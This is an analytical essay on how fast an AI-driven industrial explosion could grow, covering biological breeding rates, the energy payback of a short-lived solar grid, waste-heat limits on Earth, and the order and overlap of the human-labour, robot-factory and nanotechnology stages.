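Living cells make all their own parts. Their ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids in the exact order that a genetic message specifies. Cells therefore prove that atomically precise machinery can copy itself, but not that Drexler's dry, rigid version can. Ribosomes use a limited set of building blocks, and their products have to fold in water, so a cell can't directly make a steel beam or a jet engine.

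A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post suggested that AI could instead design insect-sized organisms that multiply quickly and then merge into large biological robots, which could build ordinary mines and factories. The commenter thought this would probably be easier than Drexler's nanotechnology, because existing life proves that biological machinery works, so some of the objections to Drexler's designs wouldn't apply. However, the commenter wasn't sure how hard it would be for AI to design the organisms.

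Another commenter called the idea unrealistic for near-term AI, which would have to understand biology far better than anyone does now. Davidson doubted that millions of small organisms could merge into one working robot, and pointed out that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce. It was also unclear how the small ones would receive instructions or adapt to what the economy needed.

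He nevertheless agreed to broaden the nanotechnology stage to include small-scale biotechnology. This makes the third stage easier to believe, since it no longer depends entirely on Drexler's designs. But engineered cells wouldn't reach the speed Drexler calculated for rigid arms, and they would still need other machines to turn their products into chips, engines and buildings.

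## What limits the fastest possible doubling

Davidson and Hadshar base their highest speed, a doubling every few days or weeks, on how fast animals breed. Binder estimates a doubling time of weeks from the physics of solar power. Growth at either speed couldn't last long on Earth, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat.

### How fast living things multiply

Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar set them aside because the tiny machines of the third stage would have to do more than multiply. These machines would also have to build other machines, which would build others in turn, until they had made everything in a modern economy. Built-in instincts or instructions from AI might control when they stop copying themselves and start building. Bacteria may be too simple for either, so Davidson and Hadshar look for the fastest-breeding animals that have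 brains.

At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day as soon as she matures. After eight days, one pair and the eggs from its first two days of laying make 202 adults. That is 101 times the starting number, or 6.7 doublings, so each doubling takes 1.2 days. This assumes that every egg survives, but even if only one in ten did, the pair would become 22 flies and the population would still double every 2.3 days.

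Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a fly's descendants could rebuild an economy, because flies are weak and have basic brains. There is also no "fruit-fly-readable code" in which AI could write instructions for them, whereas a computer chip can run any program translated into its machine code. Their more cautious example is rats, whose populations double in about six weeks in good conditions, according to a school biology textbook.

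Requiring a brain is a rough way of requiring complexity. Small machines could have a radio receiver instead of a brain if an AI in a data centre steered them. A brain is also weak evidence of manufacturing ability, since rats have brains but don't build machine tools. Neither animal shows that something can copy itself this quickly and also make other things. Making other things may add little time, though, if the machines multiply first and build them only at the end, as with Carl Feynman's miniature machine shops.

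Much of the difference in doubling time between flies and rats comes from their size. Freitas and Merkle report that the time living things take to reproduce rises with the fourth root of their mass. A 300-gram rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a one-milligram fly, and the fourth root of 300,000 is about 23. Multiplying the fly's 1.2 days by 23 gives four weeks, not far from the textbook's six. By the same rule, a 70-kilogram replicator would take about three and a half months. Choosing an animal for the comparison therefore largely means choosing a size for the machines.

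### Whether machines could beat biology

Davidson and Hadshar call days or weeks an "upper bound" on the speed, but breeding rates can't establish one. Flies whose numbers double in a day show that this speed is possible, but doubling in an hour might be possible too. Davidson and Hadshar make this point in a footnote about human strength and skill, saying it would be surprising if evolution, a blind search, had reached the physical limits. Evolution is even less likely to have reached the limit on breeding speed, since animals also have to survive winters and escape predators.

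A commenter on the forum post objected to comparing factories with flies because animals eat organic matter that other organisms have already made. The equivalent for a machine would be finding ready-made parts, with no need to smelt ore. The commenter estimated that an animal needs only about 1 megajoule (MJ) of energy to build a kilogram of itself, while industry needs about 100 MJ for a kilogram of equipment. Industrial equipment handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram, so accumulating 100 MJ takes 116 days at 10 watts and just over three years at 1 watt. If the equipment needed only 1 MJ per kilogram, as an animal does, it would take between 28 hours and 12 days. Animals' ready-made food could therefore explain most of the gap between the doubling times of flies and factories.

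Davidson replied that plants make their own food and still multiply quickly, giving duckweed as an example. The commenter found a study that supports him, in which duckweed doubled in 1.3 to 4.5 days. Living off sunlight therefore doesn't rule out doubling in days. But duckweed floats, so it needs no stem or wood, and nearly all its cells either catch light or absorb nutrients. It takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from the water. Machines built mostly from carbon might get their materials in a similar way, but an industry that needs copper and steel has to crush and melt rock.

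Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, and he doesn't think anything like them could power an economy. They can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold a large, stable shape.

Fast breeding also wouldn't make engineered organisms quick to improve. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that some faults in biological systems appear only after weeks or months. Engineers would have to wait that long to test each fix, even if the organisms doubled every day.

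### Energy payback time as a speed limit

The energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to yield the energy it took to build. Binder uses it in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to find a limit that doesn't depend on animals. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to build and yields 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't grow any faster than they could replace themselves, even if everything else were free. With a payback time of T, the growth rate g can be at most

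g = 1 / T

For this panel, that is 0.1 a day. Since new panels help to build more panels straight away, the shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 × 10 days, or about a week.

Today's main energy sources all have payback times of around a year. In Binder's input-output calculation for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the power industry takes 1.6 years to pay back its own construction, counting everything its suppliers use. Machine-tool makers take 29 days, steelmakers 19 days and the computing industry 10 days. Energy is therefore the obvious place to look for a faster design.

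Binder thinks that solar, nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants could all, at their physical limits, take only days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them. He rejects nuclear fission for rapid growth because its plants are large and slow to build. Fusion would probably be slower still, and nobody has a working plant. Wind and hydroelectric power can't expand far enough. Binder expects climate effects to force an economy to stop burning fossil fuels before they run out. This leaves solar as the main candidate for rapid growth.

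### A solar grid that lasts one year

Manufacturers design solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of a panel's weight protects it from the weather for that long. Since short-lived equipment suits a fast-growing economy, Binder designs every component to last only a year.

His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, which robots would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it would average 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate the energy used to make the panel alone in 28 hours.

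The rest of the grid takes much longer to pay back. Binder assumes that aluminium cables on steel towers carry power to the factories and that batteries supply it at night. The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, but iron ore costs almost nothing.

| Design | Payback with today's ways of making materials | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum | Doubling time, including factories and delays |
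|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 4.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days | 16 days |

The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy any technology could use to turn raw materials into finished ones. The best iron and aluminium plants already use less than about twice that, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio, so the second column is a better guide than the third.

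The last column is longer because building factories takes energy too and, as with the cost of robot factories, fast growth leaves little time to spread it over what they make. If the economy doubles every two weeks, the average smelter is only about three weeks old. For the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage, Binder's figures give a payback time, in days, of

T = 10.4 + 154g

The payback time T, in days, is 10.4 + 154g, where g is the daily growth rate. The 10.4 days is the payback time if factories cost nothing, and 154g is the extra time needed to pay for them. Setting g equal to 1 / T gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Binder then adds delays of up to twelve days for waiting or transport at every step in the supply chain. The doubling time for all four designs stays between about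 ten days and a month.

#### How much of this depends on unproven parts

Nobody yet makes these perovskite panels on a large scale. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder developed the design with help from the AI model Claude, which estimated the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. He warns readers not to take the precise numbers too seriously.

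The result is more robust than this list suggests. Cables, towers and other electrical equipment account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build the 1,000-kilometre grid, and most of that equipment is familiar technology. If the panels took five times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, the payback time would rise only from about 10 days to 18. Panels that lasted only three months would also hardly slow growth, because in an economy that doubles every 13 days, fewer than one panel in a hundred would be older than that.

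Most of Binder's factories use less equipment per dollar of output than today's, by a factor of up to six. When he gives the grid as much factory equipment per dollar of output as today's industries have, the doubling time without delays rises from 13 days to 32, which is still only about a month.

Raw materials wouldn't stop the first few doublings. The world uses about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts) of power. Building 100 terawatts of solar panels would exhaust today's reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs could probably do without caesium. Tin would run short somewhere below 1,000 terawatts. Binder's table implies that known copper resources would run out when panels covered a little over a quarter of the world's land, so manufacturers would have to replace copper with aluminium before then. Binder himself says that copper would become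 a problem only when panels covered most of the land.

### What else has to double

A fast energy supply allows fast growth but doesn't guarantee it. In the version of Binder's input-output model that still uses fossil fuels, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, or one doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. To double every 16 days, the rest of the economy would have to reproduce itself about ten times as fast as it does in that model.

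Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing. He says their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. This is the biggest gap in the case for doubling in weeks, because his 16-day limit is for one industry and doesn't cover the machines that are hardest to make.

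Nanotechnology would still need a power supply. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumes that self-copying nanomachines would use about 100 MJ for each kilogram of material they transformed. A one-kilogram factory of the kind Drexler imagined, copying itself in an hour, would therefore draw 28 kilowatts. Supplying that would take about 700 square metres of Binder's panels, which would weigh 70 times as much as the factory. Even if nothing else took any time, doubling the panels would take most of a day.

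Binder concludes, more cautiously, that if nanomachines stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, they would still need batteries and cables and would still take weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if they used all their power where they collected it.

Early nanomachines could double much more slowly. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their first-generation assembler would use 3,800 to 15,000 MJ per kilogram of copies. If it also used that much energy per kilogram to make Binder's panels, a solar-powered population would take 11 weeks to ten months to double. Ordinary factories making the same panels would grow faster.

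### How much heat the Earth can lose

The Earth stays at a steady temperature by radiating as much energy as it absorbs. Almost all the energy people use turns into heat, which the planet also has to radiate. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas compares the roughly 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the Earth with the 1.2 × 10^13 watts people used in 1998. At today's 1.8 × 10^13 watts, energy use could double about 13 times before it equalled the sunlight.

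Davidson and Hadshar say that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced "significantly more energy than it currently receives from the sun". The trouble would begin much earlier than that. A warmer planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a rough formula for the new average temperature is

temperature = 288 × (1 + H / A)^(1/4)

The temperature is in kelvin, and 288 is roughly today's average. H is the heat from energy use, and A is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts after clouds, ice and bright ground reflect the rest. The table's figures apply if the extra energy comes from a source such as nuclear power, which adds heat that would otherwise not have been released.

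| Doublings of energy use | Multiple of today's use | Heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from the heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 0.9% | 0.7°C |
| 7 | 128 | 1.9% | 1.3°C |
| 8 | 256 | 3.8% | 2.7°C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 15% | 10°C |
| 13 | 8,192 | 120% | 63°C |

Melting ice and extra water vapour would probably make the warming two to three times as large. The seventh doubling would then warm the planet by about 3 or 4°C, on top of any warming from carbon dioxide. Economic growth would have to slow at about that point to keep the planet comfortable. Shulman's budget of a thousandfold increase is too high if people are to go on living as they do now.

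At 16 days per doubling, energy use would double seven times in 16 weeks. The oceans take years to warm, so industry could grow several doublings past a safe level before temperatures rose enough to show it. Any decision to stop in time would have to be based on a calculation of the eventual warming.

#### Why solar power is different

Solar panels use energy that would mostly have heated the ground anyway, so they warm the planet only to the extent that they absorb more light than the surface they cover. If a panel that reflects 10 per cent of the light covers pale desert that reflects 30 per cent, then under average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre it adds 40 watts of heat per square metre, as much as the electricity that Binder's design delivers. Over dark ground or open sea it would add very little.

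Solar power would instead be limited by space. Binder's solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, including farms and cities. That is about 330 times today's energy use, or a little over eight doublings. Covering a tenth of the land would allow about five doublings. Floating or more efficient panels would add a few more at most.

Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) calculates that a planet like the Earth could become uninhabitable within about a thousand years if energy use grew by around 1 per cent a year, whether the energy came from the planet or from its star. Growth of 1 per cent a year for a thousand years is a 21,000-fold increase, or just over 14 doublings. By then energy use would be about twice all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so panels on the ground couldn't supply it. An economy whose energy use doubled every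 year would reach that level in about 14 years.

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) is more optimistic, estimating that economic growth could continue on a timescale of a thousand years. In its model, people can replace scarce resources, and innovation can delay the point at which heat limits growth. This helps an economy that grows through better products or lower energy use much more than it helps an industrial explosion, in which growth mostly means more machines. To keep total energy use constant, energy use per machine would have to halve each time the number of machines doubled, and the thermodynamic minimum for making materials prevents that from continuing for long.

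#### Faster growth has to stop at a smaller size

Heat also limits how many machines can keep doubling at a given speed, because faster growth means building more each day. If H is the heat that the planet can tolerate, e the energy needed to build a kilogram of machinery and T the doubling time, the largest mass that can still grow at that speed is

M = H × T / (0.693 × e)

If the seventh doubling is the limit, H is 2.3 × 10^15 watts. If e is 100 MJ per kilogram and all the energy goes into construction, machines that doubled every year could reach about a trillion tonnes before heat slowed them down, roughly the mass of all the buildings, roads and other objects people have made. Machines that doubled every 16 days would have to slow down at 46 billion tonnes, and machines that doubled every day at 2.9 billion, which is less than two years of world steel production.

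Davidson and Hadshar accept that growth will eventually have to slow until industry can expand beyond the Earth. The energy needed to leave the Earth isn't prohibitive. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 MJ, less than the 100 MJ that might be needed to manufacture it, though rockets use several times the minimum. Only a small set of machines would have to be sent if they could mine and build copies of themselves where they landed. They could also radiate their heat straight into space.

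## Whether the stages must come in this order

Davidson and Hadshar present the three stages in order but don't claim that each one depends on the one before. In a comment on the forum post, Davidson wrote that the stages "weren't meant to preclude skipping a stage". He saw some chance that industry would go straight to nanotechnology or advanced small-scale biotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that growth could start faster if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first.

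### What each stage needs from the others

An earlier stage may be necessary for a later one, may only speed it up, or may tend to come first just because it is easier to start.

| Pair of stages | Is the earlier one required? | Does it speed up the later one? | Does it tend to come earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour, then robot factories | No. People have to build the first robot factories, but human managers could direct them | Yes, by supplying skilled hands and better-run factories | Yes, because the workers already exist |
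| Robot factories, then nanotechnology | Probably not. Larger tools have to build the first molecular ones, but laboratories already own some | Yes, by supplying equipment, energy and chips for research | Probably, because today's machines are much closer to robot factories |
| AI-directed human labour, then nanotechnology | Only on a small scale, if AI leads the research before robots can do laboratory work | A little | Almost certainly |

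No stage has to reach full scale before the next can begin. The order therefore depends mostly on how quickly AI could develop each technology.

### Straight from the laboratory to nanotechnology

Several commenters on the forum post thought that a superintelligent AI would have little use for large robots. One suggested that nanotechnology might be easier to develop and faster to improve than clunky humanoids. On this view, the AI would avoid nanotechnology only if it was too dangerous or impossible, in which case the third stage would never happen. Another suspected that the AI would need only one laboratory and a few days, which would make most of the three-stage analysis irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, describes a similar route in which AI designs proteins that form simple molecular machinery, and that machinery then builds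 sturdier machinery.

These arguments neglect the possibility that nanotechnology is feasible but slow to develop. Robots would then have years to multiply first.

The two sides also assume different levels of AI capability. Davidson said that the note assumes plenty of AI labour at the level of top humans, but nothing stronger. Another participant argued that an AI whose abilities seemed magical wouldn't need an industrial explosion, and asked how AI could have become that capable without first taking over the mass production of chips.

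Even a very capable AI might need experiments. Davidson and Hadshar note that some technologies might not advance faster until industry has begun to expand, because research needs physical equipment. Suppose 1,000 laboratory benches are suitable for nanotechnology research and each experiment occupies one bench for a week. The table shows how long the research would take with those benches alone, and how long if robot factories doubled the number of benches every year.

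| Experiments needed | With 1,000 benches | With benches doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 192 years | 7.1 years |
| 1 million | 19 years | 3.8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 1 week |

Nobody knows how many experiments nanotechnology would need. If it needs millions, robot factories would speed it up enormously. If it needs 100,000 or fewer, existing laboratories could finish in less than the four to five years that Binder's model allows for the economy's first doubling. Davidson guessed that superintelligence might learn 10,000 times as much as people do from each unit of production. A similar gain in research would be enough to move from the top row to the bottom one.

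More lab benches don't speed up research when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If the work required 250 such experiments in a row, each lasting a week, it would take almost five years however many benches there were.

Simulation could replace some experiments, but one participant in the forum discussion said that accurate simulation might need far more computing power than the world has, so AI would have to expand the chip industry first. A critic replied that even crude nanotechnology would remove this limit. It might work only in a vacuum or at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but if it could copy itself until it filled a beaker, it could run a billion experiments at once. The critic acknowledged that computing power could still be a constraint before crude nanotechnology existed, but only if it was very hard to design. Running a billion experiments this way would be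 possible only after someone had built the first self-copying machine, which is the hardest part, and something would also have to measure which experiments had worked.

The first molecular machines would also have to be built with larger tools, such as microscopes and machines that make DNA. This makes nanotechnology unlikely to appear within days, but it doesn't show that robot factories have to come first, since laboratories already have these tools.

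Even the most direct route would probably start with human labour, because AI would need technicians to prepare samples and load instruments until robots could do laboratory work. Two technicians at each of the 1,000 benches would mean 2,000 people. AI would be directing human labour, but without a tenfold rise in output or a mass move into manual jobs.

### Engineered organisms as a stage of their own

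The commenter who proposed fast-growing engineered organisms thought they could arrive before nanotechnology and wouldn't need the worldwide supply chains that robots depend on. In the commenter's example, a population of a thousand insect-sized organisms, each weighing a milligram, doubles every two days. After about 50 doublings, or 100 days, the population weighs a billion tonnes, enough for ten billion biological robots of 100 kilograms each. Merging the organisms into robots would take a few more weeks.

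The arithmetic is right, but the organisms would run out of food. The last doubling adds 500 million tonnes in two days, while the world's farms harvest about 16 million tonnes of grain in that time. Animals are mostly water, so they need less dry food than their weight suggests, but even if they wasted nothing, they would need several times what farms produce. Organisms that lived on sunlight would avoid this problem. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the fastest photosynthetic bacteria can double in a day in ideal conditions, but that it is hard to maintain those conditions and to get a useful product out of the water.

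Control would be difficult too. Shulman pointed out that a brain grows with partly random connections, so every brain is different and has no port for loading a file. A new chip can run an existing AI straight away, but each grown brain would have to learn its job. Evolution could also undo the engineers' work because, as another commenter noted, making things for someone else uses energy, so variants that stopped doing it would multiply faster.

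The proposal also requires AI that is good enough to design the organisms but not so good that it can skip them. The commenter who proposed this thought that AI of near-human ability could design them with fast simulators and enough time. An opponent replied that building simulators accurate enough for this would already require a superintelligent understanding of biology. If so, engineered organisms would probably arrive at about the same time as other very small machines, and Davidson's decision to group them with nanotechnology would make sense.

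The commenter was exploring what would follow from Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions rather than making a forecast. The commenter personally expected AI to become strongly superintelligent on existing chips and have little need for ordinary industry, which might expand for a few months to two years.

### If capable robots arrive early

Stage one could be short if firms already had many capable robots when AI became able to run an economy. One forum commenter thought this might happen, citing cars and drones that mainly lack good enough software. Shulman likewise expects AI to start with equipment it can already operate, which would include cars and industrial robots. But he says manufacturers make very few robotic hands, partly because nobody has the software to control them well.

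It would take a huge number of early robots to make human workers unnecessary. Binder estimates that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. Ten million robots could do the work of 40 million people, or a little over 1 per cent of the world's workers. Replacing two billion manual workers would take 500 million robots. A smaller fleet could still shorten the human stage in jobs such as driving, where the machines already exist.

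People have the advantage of being available immediately. Shulman compares their hands to computer chips that are already installed and only need better software. He reasons that if hand movements make up about 10 per cent of the work people do now, rich countries could expand manual labour roughly tenfold by moving people into it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling. Shulman's figure seems too high, because workers would still get tired and have to wait for materials and machines even if AI did all the thinking.

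### How *AI 2027* and Shulman order the stages

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, has two endings. In the one where AI development continues at full speed, AI far exceeds human ability in every field by mid-2028. The United States and China then set up special economic zones with few regulations, and displaced workers move there for very high pay. AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of building factories, whose designs are generations ahead of existing ones. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double about once a year on its own, but trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster. By late 2029 humans have realised they are obsolete, though a few still make money by collecting old equipment for scrap.

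Shulman's sequence is very similar. Better software comes first, then existing machines, then AI-directed workers and finally robots that build robots. He imagines an industry ten times the size of today's car industry making ten billion humanoids a year, after which human physical labour would hardly matter. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes engineers quickly solving robot control, followed by a rush to build billions of robots. If that happened, people would be useful mainly until factories could make enough robots.

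*AI 2027* and Shulman's sequence both place superintelligence before most of the industrial growth, but neither goes straight to nanotechnology. This suggests that assuming superintelligence doesn't settle whether AI would skip robots. But Shulman left nanotechnology out because it is controversial, not necessarily because he expects it to come late. The two accounts also aren't independent, since *AI 2027* links to Shulman's Dwarkesh Podcast interview.

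*AI 2027* differs from Davidson and Hadshar's account more in speed than in order. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in the scenario by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029, which leaves only a year or two for the stage of AI-directed labour. The scenario's million robots a month would be 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids even by the end of 2030, although the figure may include other kinds of robot. Kokotajlo guessed that Davidson and Hadshar expected events to unfold two to four times more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Davidson replied that the two sides didn't seem very far apart.

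### Separate steps or overlapping processes

One forum commenter proposed naming each stage after what improves during it. The names would be optimisation of labour, automation of labour, and miniaturisation. The commenter considered nanotechnology a poor name for the third stage because it describes only the end point. One of the two authors replied that the new names described the underlying dynamics better, but might be too abstract.

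The proposed names make it easier to see that the processes overlap. Robots already weld car bodies, chip makers already shrink transistors, and firms already use software to plan people's work. Optimisation would also continue after robots arrived, since AI would keep improving how robot factories run. The commenter also doubted that the gain from directing people would happen only once. Davidson answered that the number of people limits the gain if technology stays the same. He conceded that "one-time gain" could mislead if AI kept finding better ways to organise companies and eventually raised output more than a hundredfold.

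Another commenter expected human and robot production to grow side by side. Existing factories would be slow to automate because much of their know-how is unwritten and governments would want to protect jobs. A government could instead create a special zone and build a fully automated supply chain there from scratch. The zone would buy what it needed from ordinary companies at first and later share its output with the rest of the country. AI could then be directing people in old factories while robots built new ones in the zone.

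But the second stage includes a threshold, when industry can make all its own parts and no longer depends on outside suppliers. Forethought's later name, "autonomous replicators", captures this, but "automation of labour" and "fully automated physical labour", the name in Davidson and Hadshar's abstract, do not. The process names better describe how an economy changes from year to year, but they don't mark the point at which growth can continue without human workers.

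### How industry would speed up AI

More factories and power plants would also provide more chips and electricity for AI. One forum commenter argued that the intelligence explosion might depend on this expansion, and Davidson agreed that it might need more energy. Industry and AI could therefore speed each other up, even if the acceleration began with AI.

The amount AI can do per dollar of computing now doubles about every eight months, or 1.5 times a year. If the number of chips also doubled once a year, AI's total capacity would double roughly 2.5 times a year, or about every five months. AI companies already buy more chips each year, but largely by taking a growing share of economic output, which can't continue forever. A robot economy could keep increasing the number of chips without increasing AI's share of output.

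Energy would become a larger part of the cost of computing if chip designs stopped improving. Shulman expects that manufacturers could still make chips perhaps ten times cheaper through mass production. But the cost of running them wouldn't fall in the same way. Suppose a chip costs $90 to make and $10 to power over its lifetime. If it became ten times cheaper to make, the total would fall from $100 to $19, and electricity would be more than half of it. Halving the price of power would then cut the total by 26 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before.

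The extra chips could also help AI develop nanotechnology by running better simulations. Robot factories could therefore bring nanotechnology forward even if they made none of the equipment for it.

The stages would be much less distinct if shortages of chips and factories held back both AI and industry from the start. Sceptical futurists expect such shortages, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In their view, AI gets slightly better, automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to improve again, so the transition takes decades. AI-directed workers, partly automated factories and smaller machines would probably all develop together.

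### What happens if people stop at one stage

Restricting one stage would slow the next only if the next stage depended on something the restriction removed. Strict limits on monitoring workers, for example, would reduce the gains from AI-directed labour and the supply of recordings for training robots. But they could also encourage firms to buy robots sooner, because limits meant to protect workers' privacy would not apply to robots.

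A limit on robot factories would slow the growth of energy and chips, and therefore of AI. The limit might have to be very strict, since in Binder's simple model even a 130-fold cut in investment delays the first doubling by only eight years. If small laboratories could develop nanotechnology, the limit might not stop the third stage. Laboratories would be much easier to hide than mines and power plants. Avoiding nanotechnology would require separate rules for research.

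Slowing AI research might not slow industry once AI is good enough to run factories. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, an oversight committee votes to slow AI development and shuts down its most capable AI. The safer replacement speeds up research 20 times at first, compared with 70 times for the AI that was shut down. Robot production still reaches a million a month by mid-2028, about six months earlier than in the ending without a slowdown. The United States and China continue to compete, and both open special economic zones before they have superintelligence. These dates illustrate the possibility, but they come from a scenario and are not results from a model.

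Competition makes every kind of restraint harder. In his interview with Forethought, Binder argues that competition makes a policy of low growth unstable. In their podcast episode, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race to expand industry. One forum commenter suggested a treaty limiting how much natural land each country could convert to industry. Other countries could use satellite images to check whether anyone was breaking it.
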